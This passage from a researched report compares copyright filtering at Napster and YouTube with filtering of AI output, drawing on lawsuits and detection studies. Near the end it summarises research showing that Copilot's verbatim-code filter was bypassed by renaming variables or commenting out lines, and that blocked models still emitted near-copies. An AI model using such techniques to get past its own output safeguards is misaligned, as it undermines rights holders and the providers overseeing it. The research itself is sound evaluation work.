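Napster also said that the companies had listed about 10% of the 8 million file names, or roughly 800,000, under the wrong song. The estimate came from Napster's own expert, Rajeev Motwani, but the examples are convincing. For the Beach Boys' "Fun, Fun, Fun", the companies had listed a recording of "Sex on the Beach" by the Vengaboys, which a user kept in a folder called "fun stuff". An automated search had produced the names, and it had probably matched the words "beach", "boys" and "fun". The companies had checked the results only for bad formatting and other obvious irregularities.

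The companies answered that at least one of the names for each work was generally right. One correct name was enough to require Napster to block that work. But Napster was supposed to block the other names too, and blocking a wrong one could remove somebody else's music. Napster said it could not check them all in three days. The owners themselves estimated that checking just part of the notices would have taken six people, working around the clock, more than a week.

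Napster blocked some music that musicians had deliberately put on the service. It filed three declarations about such cases and said the mistakes may have affected hundreds of thousands of works. That figure is vague, and Napster had reason to exaggerate it. According to Computerworld, the record companies replied that excessive blocking was "the price Napster must pay" for building a system intended for infringement.

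Even an accurate notice could lead Napster to block the wrong recordings. The companies suggested blocking by title alone, but one of the music publishers claimed a single arrangement of "Ave Maria", and Napster counted more than 200 others. Adding the artist's name helped, though not always. Metallica wanted Napster to block its studio recordings but not its live ones, and the filter blocked both. It also blocked Pat Boone's version of Metallica's "Enter Sandman". A song usually has one copyright in the composition and another in the recording. Boone's version copied the composition but not Metallica's recording, so whether blocking it was a mistake depends on which right the owner was claiming.

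A careful certificate of ownership could have settled such questions, but the eighteen record companies certified that they collectively owned more than 125,000 works, without stating which company owned which. Napster asked Patel to make each owner certify its own works. That request seems reasonable, since the order gave users no way to challenge a notice and the certificate was the main protection against a false claim.

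Napster also accused the companies of stretching the rule for unreleased songs. It said they had used the rule for songs that were already on the service and due out the next day, for songs with no release date, and for songs they did not expect to release at all. If Patel had allowed this, the companies could have avoided looking for file names by calling a song unreleased.

Neither side wanted to be responsible for finding misspellings. Users wrote names and titles such as "John Llennon" and "Let t Be", sometimes deliberately to get past the filter. The companies sent Napster misspelled file names, but Napster wanted a separate list of the misspelled words. Blocking the file name "Madanna-Like A Virgine" stopped only files with that exact name, while recording "Madanna" as a spelling of Madonna could stop many more. Napster said the companies never supplied such a list and that it first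 learned of many of the variations from their complaint to the court. The order had made both sides responsible without specifying how much each had to do, so each could blame the other for files the filter missed.

### The agreement between Anthropic and the music publishers

Orders against AI providers have so far defined their targets differently. The Munich court named nine lyrics that OpenAI must not reproduce, while an American order against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists no songs.

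Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023. They listed 500 songs in their complaint but claimed rights in millions. They asked for a preliminary injunction requiring Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and to stop training future models on unlicensed lyrics. The parties agreed on the safeguards and left the training dispute for the court. Their agreement, Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), became a court order in January 2025. Oppenheim, who had criticised Napster on the RIAA's behalf in 2001, signed it as a lawyer for the publishers.

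Anthropic must keep its safeguards on its current models and products and apply consistent ones to the inputs and outputs of new models. It may change the safeguards if the changes do not "materially diminish" their effectiveness. While the lawsuit continues, the publishers can notify Anthropic in writing that its models are still reproducing their lyrics, in whole or in part, or producing works derived from them. Anthropic must respond promptly, investigate, and explain in writing when and how it will deal with the problem, or state clearly that it will not. The publishers can then ask the judge to intervene on an expedited basis.

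Anthropic's duty is much lighter than Napster's. Anthropic has no fixed deadline for blocking anything, and it can refuse a request and defend its refusal in court. The publishers do not have to fill in a form for each song, but they have to notice the failures themselves. The agreement is practical because Anthropic has to continue something it was already doing. It would be harder to enforce if Anthropic changed its safeguards, because the publishers would have to show the new ones were materially worse, and the agreement sets no test for how well the old ones worked.

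### Blocking Ultraman

Chinese courts have gone further toward requiring services to block a character. Ultraman is the hero of a long-running Japanese science-fiction series, and the company that holds the Chinese rights has sued at least two AI image services.

In the first case, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled in February 2024 against a website whose name it withheld. The site sold access to another company's image model. After receiving the lawsuit, it blocked prompts containing the word "Ultraman". But users could still get pictures of the hero by typing "Tiga", the name of a character in the series, as Wolters Kluwer's *"Awaken, the warrior of light" What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* explains.

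The court ordered the site to take technical measures to stop users from generating infringing images. Under the court's standard, as HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* describes it, users should be able to enter prompts about Ultraman normally, but the resulting pictures must not be substantially similar to the protected ones. The site's word filter failed this standard both by missing "Tiga" and by blocking a word the court wanted people to be able to use.

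The court refused to order the site to delete Ultraman from the training data, because the site had not trained the model. It awarded the rights holder 10,000 yuan of the 300,000 claimed. According to King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, the court did not want to overburden AI providers and expected only reasonable and affordable precautions. That is hard to reconcile with its demand that no Ultraman-related prompt produce a substantially similar picture. The rights holder only had to name the character, while the site had to discover which prompts produced it and judge every result.

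An American court might find an order too vague if it told an AI provider to avoid anything substantially similar to a character. Napster lost the vagueness argument because it could search its index for the titles it was given. The AI provider would have to decide for itself what infringes, which is often what the parties are disputing.

In the second case, the court could name something more specific, an add-on for generating images of Ultraman. A platform in Hangzhou let users train and share LoRA models, small add-ons that adjust an image model to produce a particular subject or style. One user had made the Ultraman add-on from uploaded pictures, and other users could apply it to produce new ones. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributory infringement in September 2024, and a higher court upheld the decision that December. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells,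 the main reasons were that Ultraman was famous, the platform had promoted the add-ons on its home page, and the add-ons reproduced the character much more reliably than an ordinary prompt would.

Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, report that the court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons, stop offering the add-ons, and take measures to prevent further infringement. The court did not make it delete everything users uploaded. The most useful part of the order is the duty to delete the add-ons, which resembles Napster's duty to remove a named file. An add-on is a file with an address, and once the platform deletes it, nobody can use it there.

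A Shanghai court reached a different result in November 2025. A user had trained an add-on for Medusa, a character in the animated series *Fights Break Sphere*, and published it on an AI platform. The court held the user liable but not the platform. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) attributes the platform's success to its complaint mechanism, the copyright clauses in its user agreement, and the lack of evidence that it was at fault. A platform that takes such steps may therefore be able to wait for a complaint before acting, at least if it has not promoted the infringing add-on itself.

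### A song notice and a character notice

Suppose that the owner of Medusa wanted an ordinary image generator to block her, and sent it a notice like the ones Napster received.

| Information in the notice | "Enter Sandman" on Napster | Medusa in an image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Enter Sandman" | "Medusa", also the name of a monster in Greek myth |
| Artist or composer | Metallica | The series *Fights Break Sphere* |
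| Certificate | Metallica controls the rights in the song | The owner controls the rights in this version of Medusa |
| File name | "Metallica - Enter Sandman.mp3" | None until someone requests a picture |
| Variations | Misspellings such as "Metalica" | Other names, descriptions without a name, other drawing styles |

The certificate can be used for AI-generated content almost unchanged. The title and the name of the series can be used too, but they are less useful than they were on Napster. People sharing "Enter Sandman" had to give the file a recognisable name, but someone who wants a picture of Medusa can describe her face and costume without naming her or the series. If the provider blocked the word "Medusa", it would also block pictures of the Greek monster, which nobody owns, much as blocking "Ave Maria" would have removed 200 other arrangements.

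The owner would therefore have to provide pictures of the character from several angles and in different costumes, which notices to Napster did not need. The owner should also state which features it claims, since the idea of snakes for hair is thousands of years old but a particular design may be protected.

The lack of a file name is a bigger problem. On Napster, a file name proved that the song was on the service and gave Napster a specific item to block. A prompt and the picture it produced can prove that a generator can draw a character, and the Ultraman rights holder used "Tiga" this way. But blocking that exact prompt would stop only people who typed the same words, and deleting the picture would not stop the generator from making another.

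A court could still require studios to supply one sample picture for each character before the provider had to act. This would keep them from sending entire catalogues, as the record companies did. Samples should be easy to produce for famous characters. In the Guangzhou case, the prompt "Ultraman" produced a matching picture on the first try. The rule could be unfair for obscure characters, because a few failed attempts prove little. GEMA needed 176 attempts to get one of its songs out of Suno.

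Patel's rule for unreleased songs may be a better model for those cases, since it let owners give notice before any file existed if they could show that infringement was likely. A studio could try to show this by pointing to how often users generate its other characters. For an unpublished character, such a notice would matter mainly for pictures that users upload and for later models, because the current model could not have learned the design from its training data.

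The duty to look for variations would also have to change. Napster and the record companies could both search the index, so it made some sense to ask both to look for misspellings. The owner of Medusa can try its own prompts but cannot see other people's private prompts and results. If users find a description that produces her without using her name, only the provider can discover this from its records. The owner is better placed to tell the provider which uses it has licensed, so that the filter does not block customers who have paid for them.

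## Choosing a filter: what Napster tried and why each method fell short

Once notified of a song to block, Napster still had to recognise it among the files its users offered. It first filtered by file name. The record companies urged it to use hashes, identifier tags and audio fingerprints too, and in the summer of 2001 Napster switched to fingerprints.

### File names

By March 5, 2001, the day of the modified injunction, Napster had built two filters. When a user logged in, both compared the user's file names with a list the company called its negative database. Only names that passed both filters went into the index.

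The first filter searched file names for an artist and a title together. Napster explained it to the court with the file "Metallica - Sad But True.mp3". The server split the name into lower-case words, checked them one after another for a listed artist, and found "metallica". It then searched the same words for a listed title and found "sad but true". Several other songs have that title, so the server also checked that the listed one was by Metallica before it blocked the file.

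The second filter compared whole file names, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation, and blocked only exact matches. "Metallica - Enter Sandman.mp3", for example, became "metallicaentersandman". This simplification reduced about six million database entries to 115,000.

Small changes to a name were enough to defeat the first filter, as Napster's own examples show:

| File name | Did the first filter block it? | Reason |
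|---|---|---|
| Metallica - Enter Sandman | Yes | Artist and title both match |
| Enter Sandman - Metallica | Yes | Artist and title can come in either order |
| Metallica - Enter the Sandman | No | Extra word inside the title |
| Metallica - Sandman Enter | No | Title words in the wrong order |
| Metallica - Sandman | No | Missing word |
| Metallica - entersandman | No | Title words run together |

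The second filter could catch the last of these because it ignored spaces. The other three would get through unless Napster's staff had already entered each exact name on the list as a known variation.

Users altered many more file names. By late March the record companies had found "Beatles- Come tTogether", "Beatles – 1 Penny Llane" and "Beatles-Eight (piss-off RIAA) Days a Week". Other people could still find such files because Napster's search engine matched slightly misspelled names that its filters missed. When a Napster representative named three blocked songs, IT World Canada found that users could still get two of them.

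A rival service, Aimster, automated the trick. Its Pig Encoder moved the first letter of each word to the end, turning "Prelude" into "reludeP". The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking codes that protect copyrighted works. Laboratorium's satirical post *Like Selling Napster T-Shirts* (2001) suggested that Aimster was relying on the law to protect even this weak code. Napster blocked the encoded names anyway, and Aimster agreed to withdraw the program.

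A code applied automatically by an encoder was a greater threat than a stray misspelling. A spelling that one user invented hid the song from other users as well as from Napster, whereas everyone with the encoder could find everyone else's files. But Napster could download the encoder too. The Harvard Crimson's *Napster Unveils New Software* describes an informal "Napster code" of dropped vowels and added letters, which was harder to block because it had no fixed rule.

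### Keeping up with the variations

Napster paid $750,000 for six months' use of a list from Gracenote, a company with a database of CD track information. The list held about 140,000 variations and misspellings of artists' names and song titles, including 50 for the band 'N Sync, and about three million variations of file names. Napster also hired 15 people to enter variations by hand, and by April it had about 30% of its workforce on the task. A program called the police bot searched the index for suspicious names and showed them to an employee, who ticked the ones to block.

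In March, even a correct entry could take up to a day to work, because the servers loaded new entries only once a day. They had to restart each time, which disconnected millions of users.

Napster then tried to catch variations that nobody had seen before. It chose keywords from each artist and title, so that any file name containing "Jimi" and "Purple", for example, counted as Jimi Hendrix's "Purple Haze". It changed the filter to ignore numbers at the ends of words, so that it caught names like "All2 Along2 the2 Watchtower2". It also threatened to expel users who disguised file names, and it deleted posts on its bulletin boards that explained how to do it.

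Finally, Napster added a filter on searches. If a user searched for "Metallica" and "Enter Sandman", or a known variation of those words, Napster returned nothing, even if a matching file had gotten into the index. This stopped people who typed the real name but did little to stop people who had agreed on a spelling that Napster did not know.

The filters removed a lot of music. The average user offered 220 songs before filtering began, less than half that number by April 3, and 37 by the end of April, according to figures from the research firm Webnoize in The Daily Roxette's *With some difficulty, Roxette “filtered” from Napster* (2001). But these averages don't distinguish songs Napster had been notified about from music it should have left alone.

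Napster's other evidence was weaker than it sounded. In March the record companies had found over 70% of their works by searching for the correct artist and title. Napster said its improvements had cut that figure to zero, but it had just started blocking searches for those names, so the result would have been zero whatever was in the index. Napster's account of the companies' other searches was more informative. It said most now returned nothing, but admitted that some still turned up unusual variations.

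### Matching more broadly

The record companies suggested that Napster filter with its own search engine. If a user could find "Come tTogether" by searching for the Beatles song, Napster could run the same search and block the file. HITS Daily Double's *RIAA Smokes Napster Filter* describes a complaint in which the companies called Napster's methods "archaic". Hilary Rosen, the president of the RIAA, accused Napster of choosing "the most porous filter available".

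Napster replied that a search engine can return wrong results because a person picks the right one from up to a hundred file names. A filter has nobody to pick, so it would block all hundred. A search for "April Song", which one of the music publishers claimed, produced 43 file names. They included Led Zeppelin's "The Song Remains the Same", recorded at a concert in April 1977, and a Grateful Dead performance of "Bird Song" from April 1971. Both file names contained "April" and "Song", but neither recording was of the publisher's composition.

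Blocking exact titles regardless of artist would have avoided that mistake, but many songs besides "Ave Maria" share titles. When Napster checked a list of songs that musicians had authorised it to share against the Harry Fox Agency's catalogue, about 96% had the same title as at least one song there. A title-only filter would therefore have removed nearly all the music that Napster clearly had permission to offer.

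The point is sound, even though Napster chose the comparison to make it. Because a file name contains only a few words, a filter that ignores more differences between names catches more disguised copies but also blocks more unrelated songs. Napster's keyword rule carried the same risk on a smaller scale, since "Jimi" and "Purple" could both appear in the name of another recording.

### Hashes

The record companies wanted Napster to block files by their MD5 hash, a 32-character code computed from a file's contents, because renaming a file does not change its hash. But changing even one character of the contents produces an unrelated hash. For example, the MD5 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 9e107d9d without a full stop at the end and e4d909c2 with one.

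Two people who copy the same CD usually produce files that differ by far more than a character. Converting a track to MP3, known as ripping, involves several steps that can change the bytes:

- The software reads the sound from the disc, and may start a fraction of a second earlier or later than someone else's.
- The encoder cuts the sound into short blocks and compresses each one, so a different starting point shifts every block.
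- The user chooses how much detail to keep. A four-minute song takes about 3.8 megabytes at 128 kilobits a second and 5.8 megabytes at 192.
- The software writes the artist, the title and perhaps a comment into the file. Correcting a typing error there changes the hash without changing the music.

Metallica had inadvertently shown how many hashes a single song could have. In May 2000 it sent Napster a notice that, by Napster's count, listed 470,846 different hashes for about 96 works, or roughly 4,900 per work. Metallica's lawyer later put the number at 55,645, or about 580 per work. By early April 2001 Napster was blocking some 311,500 songs. At 4,900 hashes per song, a complete list would have had about 1.5 billion entries. Few artists were as popular on Napster as Metallica, so the true number was probably much lower, but it would have grown whenever somebody ripped another CD.

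Hashes would still have been a useful addition. Most people on Napster downloaded songs rather than ripping them, and an ordinary download was an exact copy with the same hash as the original. Blocking the most common copies of a hit would have stopped many transfers with hardly any wrongful blocks, if the notices were accurate. Napster objected that users could change a file's hash with free software as easily as they could change its name. Some would have, but many people never bother. However, a hash list could not protect an unreleased song, because Napster would need a leaked copy to get a hash to list.

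### Gracenote's identifier tag

The record companies also proposed using a tag from Gracenote. When someone ripped a CD with suitable software, the software looked up the track in Gracenote's database and wrote the track's Gracenote number into the MP3 file, beside the artist and title. Napster would then only have to read the number. Unlike a fingerprint, the tag was not computed from the sound, though the two are easy to confuse.

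This method had three weaknesses. Most ripping software did not add the number, which Gracenote had introduced within the past year. Users could alter or delete the number. Gracenote could also check only about 1,000 files a second, while Napster said it needed at least 100,000. The requirement was high because Napster had to check a user's whole list of files at every login.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint, unlike a tag, is computed from the sound. The software typically turns the MP3 back into a sound wave, divides it into short slices, and records how much energy each slice has at low, middle and high pitches. Two rips of the same CD have different bytes but almost the same pattern of energy, because they sound alike.

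The software then searches a database for the closest pattern. Suppose each fingerprint is a string of 1,000 ones and zeros. Two rips of the same recording might differ in 30 places, while two unrelated songs would differ in about 500, as two series of coin tosses would. A filter that treats anything under 200 differences as a match would recognise the second rip and ignore the unrelated song. Raising the limit catches copies that have been altered more heavily, but eventually it also catches other recordings that sound similar.

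Companies were already selling this technology when the injunction began. eWeek's *Napsters Nine Lives* (2001) reports that Audible Magic and Cantametrix were offering to help Napster with its policing. Cantametrix said it could identify a song in under half a second. Both companies claimed nobody could alter a fingerprint without noticeably changing the music. David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, predicted that filters would deter average users but not slightly more skilled ones.

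In its April 3 report, Napster told Patel that fingerprinting was not yet feasible. Vendors had developed it only in the past few months and had never used it on a large scale. Their databases covered at most a small fraction of commonly played songs, and their systems were probably too slow. Yet about two weeks later, as idobi's *Napster Adds New Fingerprinting Technology* reports, Napster licensed fingerprinting from Relatable, a Virginia company.

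Relatable's system fingerprinted the first 30 seconds of a song and sent the fingerprint to a server for matching. According to Stereophile's *First Watermarking and Now Fingerprinting?*, the company claimed that the server could handle more than 5,000 matches a second and that it had already fingerprinted about a million tracks. At that speed, twenty servers would have reached Napster's figure of 100,000 matches a second, and Napster was already running about 150 servers for its index. This was a vendor's claim and did not include the work of computing the fingerprints, but it makes Napster's objection about speed look weak. Its objection about databases proved much stronger.

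Relatable's Pat Breslin was careful not to promise a quick solution, because nobody had installed such a system on this scale before. Sceptics told idobi that users could get past the software by cropping a track, adjusting its bass and treble, or making it louder. Cropping could defeat a system that measures only the first 30 seconds, because cutting the start changes which 30 seconds it measures.

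### The switch in the summer of 2001

Napster's servers never held the recordings, so the company needed new software on its users' computers. On Friday, June 29, it disabled every earlier version of its program and made users install version 10.3. By the following Monday it had suspended all file transfers.

Napster's *Q&A on Temporary Suspension of File Transfers* blamed the databases rather than the fingerprinting itself. By then, copyright owners had notified Napster of more than 800,000 works, but "a complete reference database of audio fingerprints for noticed works just doesn't exist". Napster had therefore kept its older filters running alongside the new one. In tests, it found that the rebuilt databases were letting through files it should have blocked.

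Relatable's million tracks did not necessarily include all 800,000 works. Many notices also came from music publishers, who owned compositions rather than recordings. Dozens of artists might have recorded the same composition, and Napster would need a fingerprint of each recording.

The new system also blocked too much. Napster had hoped that version 10.3 would restore music by independent artists that the name filters had wrongly removed, but The Register's *Napster still down* (2001) reported that it seemed to have blocked material Napster was allowed to distribute. Napster had warned users that few files would be available until its software had identified them. Zeidler's *Napster song-swapping temporarily out of order* reported Webnoize's finding that the average user was sharing 1.5 songs in late June, down from 220 in February.

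Napster soon claimed that its system was more than 99% successful, but the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that this did not satisfy Patel. Napster argued on appeal that Patel could not require it to look beyond file names. Judge Beezer (2002), in *A&M Records v. Napster*, rejected this argument for the Ninth Circuit because Napster was still searching files listed on its own index. Patel could require the new filter because the old one had failed and renaming a file did not defeat the new one. But some works Napster had been notified about were still getting through.

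### Content ID

Fingerprinting became routine within a few years. Audible Magic later supplied it to services such as SoundCloud and Vimeo. YouTube launched its own system, Content ID, in 2007 under pressure from a $1 billion lawsuit by the media company Viacom.

A record label or film studio gives YouTube a reference file for each work. YouTube computes a fingerprint of the file and compares every upload with it. If part of a video matches, the software claims the video for the owner, who has chosen in advance whether to block it, take the advertising revenue or track its audience. The system first checks for a matching recording. If it finds none, it can compare the melody to detect a cover version.

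Copyright owners made 2.5 billion claims through YouTube's Content ID in 2025, 14% more than the year before (Van der Sar, 2026, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*). *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) reports from YouTube's figures that users disputed only 0.51% of the claims and won 67% of those disputes. That is about 12.8 million disputes, of which about 8.5 million succeeded, or about one successful dispute for every 300 claims.

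The actual error rate could be higher or lower than one in 300. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that many creators don't dispute wrong claims because they fear losing their channels. But an uploader also wins if the owner doesn't respond within 30 days, so some successful disputes may have been against accurate claims. Disputes also don't count the copies that the software missed. Owners find some of those themselves, and they made about 6.9 million claims by hand in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

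Arnórsson and colleagues tested Content ID by uploading music whose copyright status they knew. In a July 2026 draft, they report that the matching was generally accurate but the enforcement was not. Content ID flagged about 90% of the works represented by major labels and only about half of the others. It also flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because the ownership information was incomplete or unverified. For example, YouTube does not ask owners when a copyright expires, so a claim can remain in place after the copyright has ended.

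YouTube says people also still try to evade the system by changing the pitch of the sound, mirroring the picture or putting a frame around it. Very brief excerpts can escape too. YouTube adjusts its software to catch such copies, but says it cannot make the software so sensitive that it claims works that are merely similar.

### A matter of a few years

Napster's inability to recognise an ordinary copy of a known recording was thus temporary. Six years after Napster shut down its transfers, YouTube had a working system, and few people today would call the task infeasible. If Patel had issued her order in 2010, Napster would probably have blocked far more of the noticed songs and far less other music.

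Better software was only part of the reason. YouTube stores the uploaded files on its own computers and can take its time examining each one, whereas Napster had to check files on other people's computers as they logged on. Content ID also gives owners a reason to cooperate. More than 90% of YouTube's copyright enforcement ends with the owner taking the revenue instead of removing the video, and YouTube had paid out $12 billion by 2024. Record companies that were trying to stop Napster had much less reason to help it build a complete library of fingerprints.

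YouTube has not met the standard that Napster failed, either. Nobody requires Content ID to catch every copy of every work, and YouTube says that it does not.

### The need for a reference copy

Even the best fingerprinting software can't identify a recording without a reference fingerprint to match, so an owner who has never supplied a recording gets no protection. This may partly explain why YouTube's Content ID flags fewer works from smaller labels. YouTube gives direct access mainly to owners with large catalogues, and many independent musicians have to go through a distributor that takes a fee or a share of the revenue.

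For unreleased songs, though, fingerprints are better than names or hashes, because the record company already has the finished recording and can supply it before anyone leaks a copy.

A match also shows only that two pieces of sound are alike, not whether the uploader has a licence or whether the person who supplied the reference owns it. A fingerprint of a studio recording usually does not match a live performance of the same song, because the sound is different. Melody matching helps with live performances, but it also needs a reference, and a new AI-generated song may resemble an older one without closely matching its recording or tune.

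## Recognising infringement in AI output

YouTube's Content ID only has to check whether an upload contains a recording or melody from its library. A filter on an AI service would have to decide whether a newly made sentence, picture or song infringes copyright, and there may be no copied passage to find. How hard that is depends on what the model has borrowed. Software can reliably find text or recordings that a model repeats exactly or almost exactly. It can recognise most famous characters, but it may also block lookalikes that nobody owns. It still cannot reliably identify borrowed plots and melodies.

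### What a filter would have to decide

In the US, an owner alleging infringement must prove that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY* describes the usual test as whether an ordinary person would overlook the differences and conclude that one work came from the other.

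Most works also contain material that nobody owns, such as facts, ideas and stock characters, so judges can apply a stricter test that compares only the protected parts. For computer programs, they can use a procedure called abstraction-filtration-comparison. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) describes this as breaking the program into components, setting aside the unprotected ones, and comparing what remains.

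Even a substantially similar output may be lawful, for instance as a licensed use or a parody. The user may also change the output before using it. The lawyer Randall McCarthy told Bloomberg Government that nobody has ever been guilty of infringement "before you're done painting".

A filter can measure how similar an output is to the works it has on file, but that score does not answer these other questions. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) therefore treats detection scores as signals for reducing risk, not as findings of infringement. The same caution applies to the accuracy figures published for detectors, because researchers or their volunteers, rather than a court, decided which test items counted as infringing.

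### Verbatim text and recordings

The simplest text filter stores every run of, say, ten words from the protected works and looks up every run of ten words in the model's answer. Suppose that an invented novel contains this sentence:

> The old lighthouse keeper counted seven grey ships before the fog came in.

The sentence has 13 words, so it contains four runs of ten consecutive words. If a model repeats it but writes "black" instead of "grey", the filter lets it through because none of the four runs matches. The changed word is the seventh, which falls in every run.

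A filter that matched runs of five words would catch the altered copy, because four of the copy's nine five-word runs avoid the changed word. One of these is "The old lighthouse keeper counted". But another, "before the fog came in", could easily occur in other books. Shorter runs let a filter catch more altered copies, but also make it wrongly block more ordinary phrases.

This method needs the text of every work it protects. Storage is manageable because the filter can use a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses an entry but occasionally reports one that isn't there. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes a system that indexes every run of 25 characters, joins overlapping matches into longer quotations, and is guaranteed to find any exact quotation of at least 25 characters. It would also catch the lighthouse sentence, since 40 characters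 match before the changed word and 30 after it.

A filter that finds every exact quotation can still miss copies. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), using a filter that ran while the model was writing. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The filter blocked any token that would have completed a run of ten tokens from its index, and the model used another. They tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, which also features in the NVIDIA case. An index of the repeated runs in the Pile's 800 gigabytes took up only 1.6 gigabytes.

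The filter made the output much less similar to the training text, but some of the output was still nearly identical. The models produced misspellings, different punctuation, or "&" in place of "and". Napster's users had deliberately made the same kinds of changes to file names, but nobody intended the models' changes. When the filter ruled out the most likely token, the next most likely was often a variant of it, and the model then continued the memorised passage.

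The researchers also tested Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, which had a filter against suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. They started typing a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, and Copilot stopped suggesting the rest. When they gave the variables French names, Copilot completed the function with French names throughout. Putting a comment symbol at the start of each line also got around the filter.

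These models are old, but the weakness remains because newer ones can rewrite text more thoroughly. The usual remedy is fuzzy matching, which allows for some differences. One version counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "grey" to "black" takes five changes in a sentence of 75 characters, so the two versions are about 93% alike, and a filter that flags text at least 90% alike would catch the copy.

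Using another measure of overlap, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as much memorised text as a search for exact copies did. They warned that some of the extra matches might not look like copying to a person. Fuzzy matching also misses real paraphrases. "Seven ships had gone by when the mist reached the man in the lighthouse" describes the same event but shares few words in the same order.

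For recordings, fingerprints serve the same purpose as fuzzy matching. In *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem*, Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues (2026) shifted the pitch of 20-second song extracts by up to four semitones in either direction and changed their tempo by up to 10%. Software designed to recognise different versions of a song identified 95% of the altered extracts.

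A provider that has a copy of the work can no longer claim it has no reliable way to identify verbatim or lightly altered copies. A filter containing the nine lyrics from the Munich case against OpenAI could find them in ChatGPT's answers. It would still flag some lawful uses, such as a review that quotes a chorus, because the quoted words would match the lyrics.

### Recognisable characters

Because an image model can draw a character in new scenes, a filter has to recognise the character and not a particular picture.

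Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, compared several ways of doing this. They used three image models to generate pictures related to ten cartoon characters, then picked out 30 that they considered infringing and 30 that they did not. Each method gave a picture a score for its similarity to the original character and flagged it if the score passed a threshold. The paper reports combined scores, which imply these counts:

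| Method | Infringing pictures caught, out of 30 | Other pictures wrongly flagged, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing pixels | 30 | 29 |
| Image fingerprint | 30 | 25 |
| Detector trained on AI copies of pictures | 29 | 22 |
| GPT-4o following the CopyJudge procedure | 25 | 0 |

The first three methods caught nearly all the infringing items only because they flagged nearly every item. The researchers had chosen the threshold that maximised each method's combined score, and a stricter one would have wrongly blocked fewer items but missed more. The fingerprint did much better on ten famous artworks, classifying 54 of 60 pictures correctly, compared with 56 for GPT-4o. A copy of a painting probably keeps the painting's composition, while a new picture of a cartoon mouse need not resemble any earlier one.

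CopyJudge adapts the courts' procedure for software. It uses GPT-4o, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures as well as text. GPT-4o first describes the elements of both pictures, such as their composition and colors, and sets aside the ones that nobody owns. Three instances of the model then score what is left, exchange their reasons, and revise their scores for up to five rounds. Another instance gives the final score. CopyJudge also includes examples that people had already scored.

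The result is impressive, but it comes from 60 pictures that the researchers chose by hand. On 4,000 image pairs that people had rated for similarity, the procedure was right 76% of the time, slightly less often than the detector trained on that kind of data.

A harder test produced far more wrongful blocks. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) used 200 pictures for each of five characters: Spider-Man, Batman, Iron Man, Superman and Super Mario. Many were deliberate lookalikes, made by telling an image model to draw something similar while steering it away from the character. Human volunteers decided the doubtful cases.

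Without examples, Claude 3.5 caught every infringing picture of all five characters. But only 42% of the Spider-Man pictures it flagged were infringing, and even for Super Mario, its best character, the figure was only 64%. Those percentages almost equal the proportion of infringing pictures that the paper reports for each set, so the model seems to have flagged nearly every picture. Examples helped somewhat, raising the Super Mario figure to 75%. GPT-4o had similar trouble.

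Both studies used GPT-4o, so the difference in their results probably comes from the task. CopyJudge showed it the original picture beside the generated one and instructed it to discount common features, and the non-infringing pictures may have been easier to rule out. In the test with lookalikes, a red-and-blue costume was apparently enough to make a model answer "Spider-Man".

Both studies used models from 2024. Today's models are considerably better at interpreting pictures and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Researchers already use such models to check pictures on a large scale. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) used one to check the output of 14 image generators for 201 characters, celebrities and logos, and found recognisable examples from all 14. Most of the team work for Sony, which owns many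 characters, but they distinguish recognising a character from meeting the legal test. Somebody still has to decide how many of Spider-Man's features another masked hero may have, however good a model is at recognising Spider-Man.

Very high scores in this field deserve a close look at the test. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (Chowdhury and Tonmoy, 2026) reports a detector that caught 138 of 139 infringing videos and wrongly flagged none of 112 others. The detector uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a picture, text or piece of music so that similar items get similar lists. It averages the embeddings of a video's frames and looks for the closest match among 250 reference images of 50 copyrighted subjects.

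But the researchers had made each infringing video by feeding one of those same reference images into a video generator. They made the other videos with a different generator, from text prompts about invented characters. Differences between the generators may therefore have helped the detector, and it was not tested on close lookalikes. The experiment does show that a service can catch customers who upload a film still and ask for an animation of it, if the service has the still. It is much weaker evidence that a service can catch a character that the model reproduces from its training. Because the method averages the frames, it ignores their order, so it could not recognise copied choreography.

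Most of these methods compare the output with a reference picture. A vision-language model can work without one, as Claude 3.5 did in the test with lookalikes, but it then relies on what it learned about the character in training, which doesn't help with new or obscure characters. *AMCR* (2025), a framework for assessing generated images, assumes that an owner has already found a suspicious picture and supplied the original for comparison. A filter that relies on references has no owner to identify the right one, so it has to search a whole library, and every character added to the library increases the chance of a false match.

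A provider could therefore build a filter that usually works for famous characters drawn in a recognisable way. Existing models could recognise Spider-Man in a new pose, especially if the studio has supplied pictures. The claim of "no reliable identification" remains fair for obscure characters without reference pictures, and for borderline cases where it is unclear whether a lookalike is a copy.

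### Plots without a copied passage

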